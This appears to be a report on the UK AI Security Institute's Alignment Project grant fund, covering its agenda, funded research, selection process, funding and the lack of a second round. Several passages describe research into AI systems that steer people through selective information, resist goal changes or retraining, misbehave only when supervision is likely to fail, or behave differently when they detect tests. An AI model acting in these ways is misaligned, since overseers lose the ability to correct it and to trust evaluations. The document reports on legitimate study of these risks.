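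**Rules and information.** Bergemann, Morris and colleagues work on mechanism design, the economics of setting rules so that people pursuing their own ends still produce the result the rule-maker wants. They combine it with information design, which is about who gets to know what. An example by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow shows why information matters. A judge will convict if a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report all findings truthfully but may choose the investigation. An investigation that flags all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent will flag 60 of every 100 defendants. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. An AI system could steer people in the same way without lying.

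The project will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. It will also study what a system should remember. Developers can make an AI system forget, which employers can't do to their staff, and a system with no memory of earlier tests might find it harder to recognise the next one. The existing theory needs some changes to fit AI systems, because economists usually take people's goals as given, while training can change an AI system's goals in response to what it does. UK AISI asks what happens when the system knows this and tries to avoid having its goals changed.

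An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, during training. Most optimisers behave rather like a ball rolling downhill, where height represents the model's error. The ball loses energy and settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. G. Bruno De Luca and Silverstein developed Energy Conserving Descent, a method that behaves more like a ball without friction. Its movement follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can work out where it is likely to end up.

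Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a useful scale and examine whether changing the attention blocks of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, makes it faster. Then they want to see whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This last step looks the hardest, because the distribution describes a model's weights, and researchers can know a lot about those without knowing how the model will behave.

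**Rare failures.** Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and seeing none would rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. If people then used the model a billion times, it would fail about a thousand times. Jiang plans to estimate such rates with statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events, according to Amii (2026), her research institute in Alberta. Engineers, for instance, estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

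The agenda raises the possibility that an AI system, unlike a flood, might misbehave only in the rare cases where it expects human supervision to fail. Ordinary errors may reveal little about how often that would happen.

**Models that notice tests.** The Tübingen team is working on a closely related weakness, which is that every estimate from testing assumes a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The team will develop ways to detect a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity, and ways to change that activity while the model runs. It also plans to deliberately train models that show the problem, so that other researchers can test remedies on them. The ELLIS Institute promises to release the results openly. When UK AISI wrote the agenda, nobody had shown that changing a model's internal activity was reliable enough to be a central technique.

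Kong's project addresses a similar question about correcting models. Developers can retrain a released model when it starts to cheat, but some models may resist the change. Brooks writes that Kong wants to establish whether developers can trust retraining as a safety measure or need something more fundamental.

AISI had cited several of the winners before it funded them. The agenda cites Bergemann and Morris on information design, Abdelnabi on test awareness and Bengio on Scientist AI. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because anyone writing such an agenda would cite the leading people in each field, who also tend to write strong applications. It does suggest that the agenda was a fair guide to what AISI would support.

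Research papers that credit the fund have started to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) lists grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining comes between a model's first training on a huge body of text and the later training that turns it into an assistant. In March, OpenAI had published work on how far midtraining's effects on alignment carry over to new situations. The September paper reports experiments that its researchers planned and ran with help from AI.

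### The dispute over theory

When the project launched, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad", and gave information theory, game theory and cognitive science as examples. The agenda is certainly broad. About five of its eleven areas are mainly theory and another five mainly experiment, which is an even split but still a lot of theory for a field where much of the work consists of experiments on language models.

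When AISI published the agenda, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". It also acknowledged that some areas got more detail because AISI's own teams and their collaborators had worked on them, which is why so many questions concern debate. Debate may well be neglected, but AISI is not the most neutral judge of that because debate is its own speciality.

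Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, told users of the proof-checking language Lean that a core theme of the fund was to get more theorists and software verification experts, including newcomers, working on safety. AISI invited such people to a conference in London that October. Theory suits newcomers because a complexity theorist can start on a problem about debate without a laboratory or access to a company's models. Irving also mentioned the work of Timaeus, the group whose researchers later founded Resolution with him.

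UK AISI wrote in its research agenda that an alignment method needs a theoretical argument for why it works, data to test that argument, and engineering to make it run efficiently, without which a theoretical protocol is useless. UK AISI has since made a more direct case for cognitive science. It argues that developers depend on human judgement at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to supervising finished systems, yet researchers have hardly examined how reliable that judgement is.

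OpenAI defended this kind of research when it announced its grant. It argued that leading companies are best placed to do work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of useful research. It also wanted some research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems. Outsiders who start from different assumptions are less likely to fail in the same way as the companies.

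This is a good argument for funding theorists, though it also suits OpenAI, which keeps the experiments on its most advanced models in-house. It is less convincing as a reason for outsiders to leave experiments to the companies. A developer has a commercial interest in a good test result even if its model behaved well only because it noticed the test, so there is good reason to pay a team in Tübingen to check for this.

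## How applications became grants

A university complexity theorist who wanted £300,000 to work on debate, for example, had six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, to send UK AISI a short expression of interest. UK AISI planned to sift all the applications quickly and then examine the best ones closely. Its staff already knew this procedure from the Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme that opened in March 2025 and, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, worked in much the same way.

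| Step | Who decides | Planned date | Projects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and due diligence | The Alignment Project team | By 17 September 2025 | Not published |
| Expression of interest | Research sponsors at AISI | 17 September | 101 |
| Revision with a sponsor | No decision at this step | Until 15 October | Not published |
| Assessment of the full application | A panel, which makes recommendations | Before the funding decision | Not published |
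| Funding decision | The selection board | 5–19 November | 60 |
| Grant agreement | The funder or funders and the host organisation | Within two weeks of receipt | Not published |

### The first cut

AISI first checked whether the lead applicant was eligible. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with an eligible university, research body, charity or company, and the contract had to last as long as the grant. AISI told doctoral students that they could join a team but usually couldn't lead one, because most universities don't employ them. If a student-led proposal made the shortlist anyway, AISI would ask the team to make an employee the lead applicant.

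The Alignment Project team then checked the host organisation's legal registration, finances and risk of fraud. Nationality did not matter. Either AISI or its coalition partners could remove an applicant at this early stage if the applicant's information did not satisfy them.

The expression of interest allowed 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five earlier publications or other pieces of work. AISI experts called research sponsors judged these forms on five criteria. A project had to be relevant to alignment or control, feasible with the time and money requested, and more than a small improvement on existing work. It also had to be actionable, which meant producing something definite that other people could use, and applicants had to show that their team could do the work.

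An application had to pass on all five criteria, although UK AISI also told applicants that it judged expressions of interest "holistically". Presumably it used its overall impression to choose among the proposals that passed.

A proof could pass the "actionable" test, because AISI accepted research papers as results and had no preference between theory and experiment. The test of the team was probably harder on people changing careers. AISI invited applications from people who were only beginning to explore alignment, but warned that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work "in the field". The grant to the economists Bergemann and Morris suggests that a strong record in another discipline could be enough.

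AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. If 800 applicants had all used their full word allowance, reviewers would have had nearly a million words to read. They could start on early applications in August, but people often apply at the last minute. If AISI kept to its date, most applications can't have had more than a brief reading.

In a Bluesky post that November, Irving (2025) wrote that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed the applications and found about 100 of them "very promising". Most or all of the sponsors were therefore probably members of that team, which was also behind the fund's research agenda. Their decisions mattered more than any later ones, because about 700 of the 740 or more unsuccessful applications failed at this stage. AISI gave those applicants no individual feedback.

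### From the shortlist to a grant

AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor who knew their subject. The applicant and sponsor had three to four weeks to expand the initial 1,200-word application into a full proposal with a project plan and a detailed budget. The sponsor could help narrow the question, point out weaknesses in the method and check the proposal before it was submitted. AISI later reported that applicants had also worked on their "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would make AI safer. This help would have been especially valuable to a theorist who was new to the field and had never had to make that case.

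After a month of such work, a sponsor is likely to want the proposal to succeed. AISI kept the sponsor off the panel that assessed the finished application, to prevent what it called "advocacy bias". It also barred the sponsor from telling the applicant the result.

It is unclear how far this separation went. UK AISI said in its guidance that the panel was independent of "assigned" sponsors, which might allow a sponsor to help with one application and then assess a rival application for the same money. But in its answers to applicants, UK AISI said the panel was independent of the research sponsors in general, which would rule that out.

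The panel made recommendations and the selection board made the decisions. In February 2026 UK AISI referred to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", apparently the same two bodies. The new name suggests that the board evened out differences between strict and generous reviewers, but AISI did not describe how the board worked. AISI had promised applicants that asking for a larger grant would not hurt their chances if they could justify the cost, and that the board would not favour quick results over long-term ones.

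The board's approval may not have been enough, because each member of the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. CIFAR, for instance, chose the four Canadian projects, two of them led by researchers at Amii. AISI's guidance doesn't cover what would happen if the board approved a project that no funder wanted, or if a funder wanted one that the board had rejected.

The theorist's university then had two weeks to sign a grant agreement, whose terms were usually not negotiable. AISI wanted work to begin within another two weeks, but would accept a later start if a team still had to hire. The money came monthly in arrears against milestones. The sponsor, who had stayed out of the assessment, then rejoined the process, typically through a monthly call. If the team could not finish the project, the funders could stop paying and ask for part of the money back. The researchers'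 side owned any intellectual property, but the Alignment Project had a free licence to use it.

### Success rates and the size of grants

AISI reports receiving "800+" applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 12.6% of applications reached the shortlist and 59% of those received a grant, for an overall success rate of at most 7.5%. The funded projects came from eight countries.

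The average grant of £450,000 is a rough estimate, because the £27 million may include compute credits or money left over. The number of projects is also slightly uncertain, since UK AISI later described it as "over 60".

Even an exact average would be a poor guide to the size of a typical grant, because grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If 24 projects received £1 million each and the other 36 received about £83,000 each, the average would be £450,000, but no project would have received close to that amount. The four Canadian grants are at the low end, at roughly £90,000 each for the first year if the published sums are in Canadian dollars.

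Irving's post gives another reason for caution. He put the fund's shortfall at £13 million to £17 million. With the original £15 million, that makes £28 million to £32 million, or about £300,000 for each of the 100 promising projects. Yet £27 million paid for only 60. The funded projects may have cost more than the others, Irving may never have expected to fund all 100, or the 60 grants may have cost much less than £27 million.

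### Three months late

AISI told applicants to expect a decision between 5 and 19 November 2025. The government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, three months after the later date. The winners may well have heard privately before then, but AISI hasn't published the date it told them.

Irving appealed for funders on 27 November, eight days after the last planned date for decisions. AISI evidently still hoped to pay for more projects than it could afford, and by February it had another £12 million. It may have delayed some or all of the decisions until that money arrived. This is plausible, but neither AISI nor the government has said so. Ministers may also have delayed the announcement until the AI summit in India.

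At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the added £12 million for about 27 more. OpenAI's contribution alone would cover 12. Nearly half the projects may therefore have depended on members who joined late, even if those members had no say in which projects were chosen.

### How independent the choices were

OpenAI stated that its grant did not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced the grant, and AISI had picked out its hundred promising projects by November at the latest. But AISI's rules allowed funders to score applications themselves. OpenAI's statement implies that it did not do so, and no published scoring record exists to verify this.

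One of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, also links it to OpenAI. Transformer identified him as a member of OpenAI's board when the Alignment Project began in July 2025. OpenAI was not yet a funder, so its funding did not lead to his appointment as an adviser. Neither AISI nor OpenAI mentioned his two positions when they announced OpenAI's grant, and it is not public whether he had any part in arranging it.

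Yoshua Bengio advises the fund, and his non-profit, LawZero, received one of its grants. Several other advisers work for organisations that do similar research, including Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research and Sydney Levine at Google DeepMind. Of the eleven projects that AISI or the winners' institutions have described, LawZero's is the only one led from an organisation that an adviser founded or works for.

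Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a small field. The people best able to advise on alignment research tend to run the groups that do it, and a rule against funding those groups would exclude some of the strongest applicants. Funders usually ask people with an interest in an application to leave the room when it is discussed.

Bengio may have had no grant decisions to recuse himself from, because the AI Security Institute has published nothing that gives its advisers a part in choosing grants. Advisers could still have affected the choice indirectly, since sponsors judged relevance partly by the published research priorities, which already included LawZero's Scientist AI. An adviser who helped set those priorities could therefore have helped his own project before anyone applied. There is no evidence that Bengio suggested including Scientist AI.

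LawZero's website has also carried a short profile of Irving, who reviewed applications. The profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists his post at AISI as his only affiliation and gives him no role at LawZero. A reviewer would normally explain such a connection to colleagues, and AISI has not published any declarations of interest. The profile is not evidence of a conflict of interest, since an organisation might publish such a profile for many reasons.

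UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, which was sensible because many applications failed at that stage. However, it made this promise in a single sentence and did not explain what counted as a conflict, who had to declare one or what happened next. Excluding a project's sponsor from the panel prevents people from marking proposals they helped to write, but it does not address panel members who have friends or former colleagues among the applicants.

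AISI doesn't name the sponsors, the panel or the selection board in its instructions to applicants or its announcement of the grants. Nor does it say there whether the panel included anyone from outside AISI, or whether anyone stood aside from a decision. Some secrecy is normal, because reviewers are franker when applicants can't identify them. But AISI could keep individual reviews confidential and still publish a list of the people involved and the number of times someone stood aside. There is no public sign that anyone acted improperly, but without this information outsiders can't confirm that the safeguards worked.

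### The second round

UK AISI and the UK government had both promised a second round for the summer of 2026. In March, UK AISI still expected to reopen applications that summer. By August, it had updated the fund's website to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

That wording doesn't rule out a round in 2027, and AISI has not announced that the fund is over. AISI also said it expected to run "further academic grant programs". If it meant "academic" literally, those programmes would exclude the companies and charities that could apply to the Alignment Project, including non-profits like LawZero.

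AISI gave no reason for the change. The simplest explanation would be a lack of money, since according to the same page, the first round used the whole £27 million. Irving's essay about leaving, *Reflections on AISI*, does not mention the fund. He gives family reasons for his move back to California and plans to keep advising AISI.

The Alignment Project's website directs researchers to AISI's general grants page for news. That page lists two schemes, both older than the Alignment Project. One funded research on risks to society's wider systems, such as hospitals and power grids, and closed after choosing 20 projects. The other, the Challenge Fund, pays at most £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual limit. The page still advertises a webinar on 12 June, evidently in 2025, so it could be missing a newer call.

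The change matters most to the 41 teams that reached the shortlist without winning a grant. Many had presumably spent weeks improving their proposals with an AISI expert. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise and resubmit their proposals in a later round.
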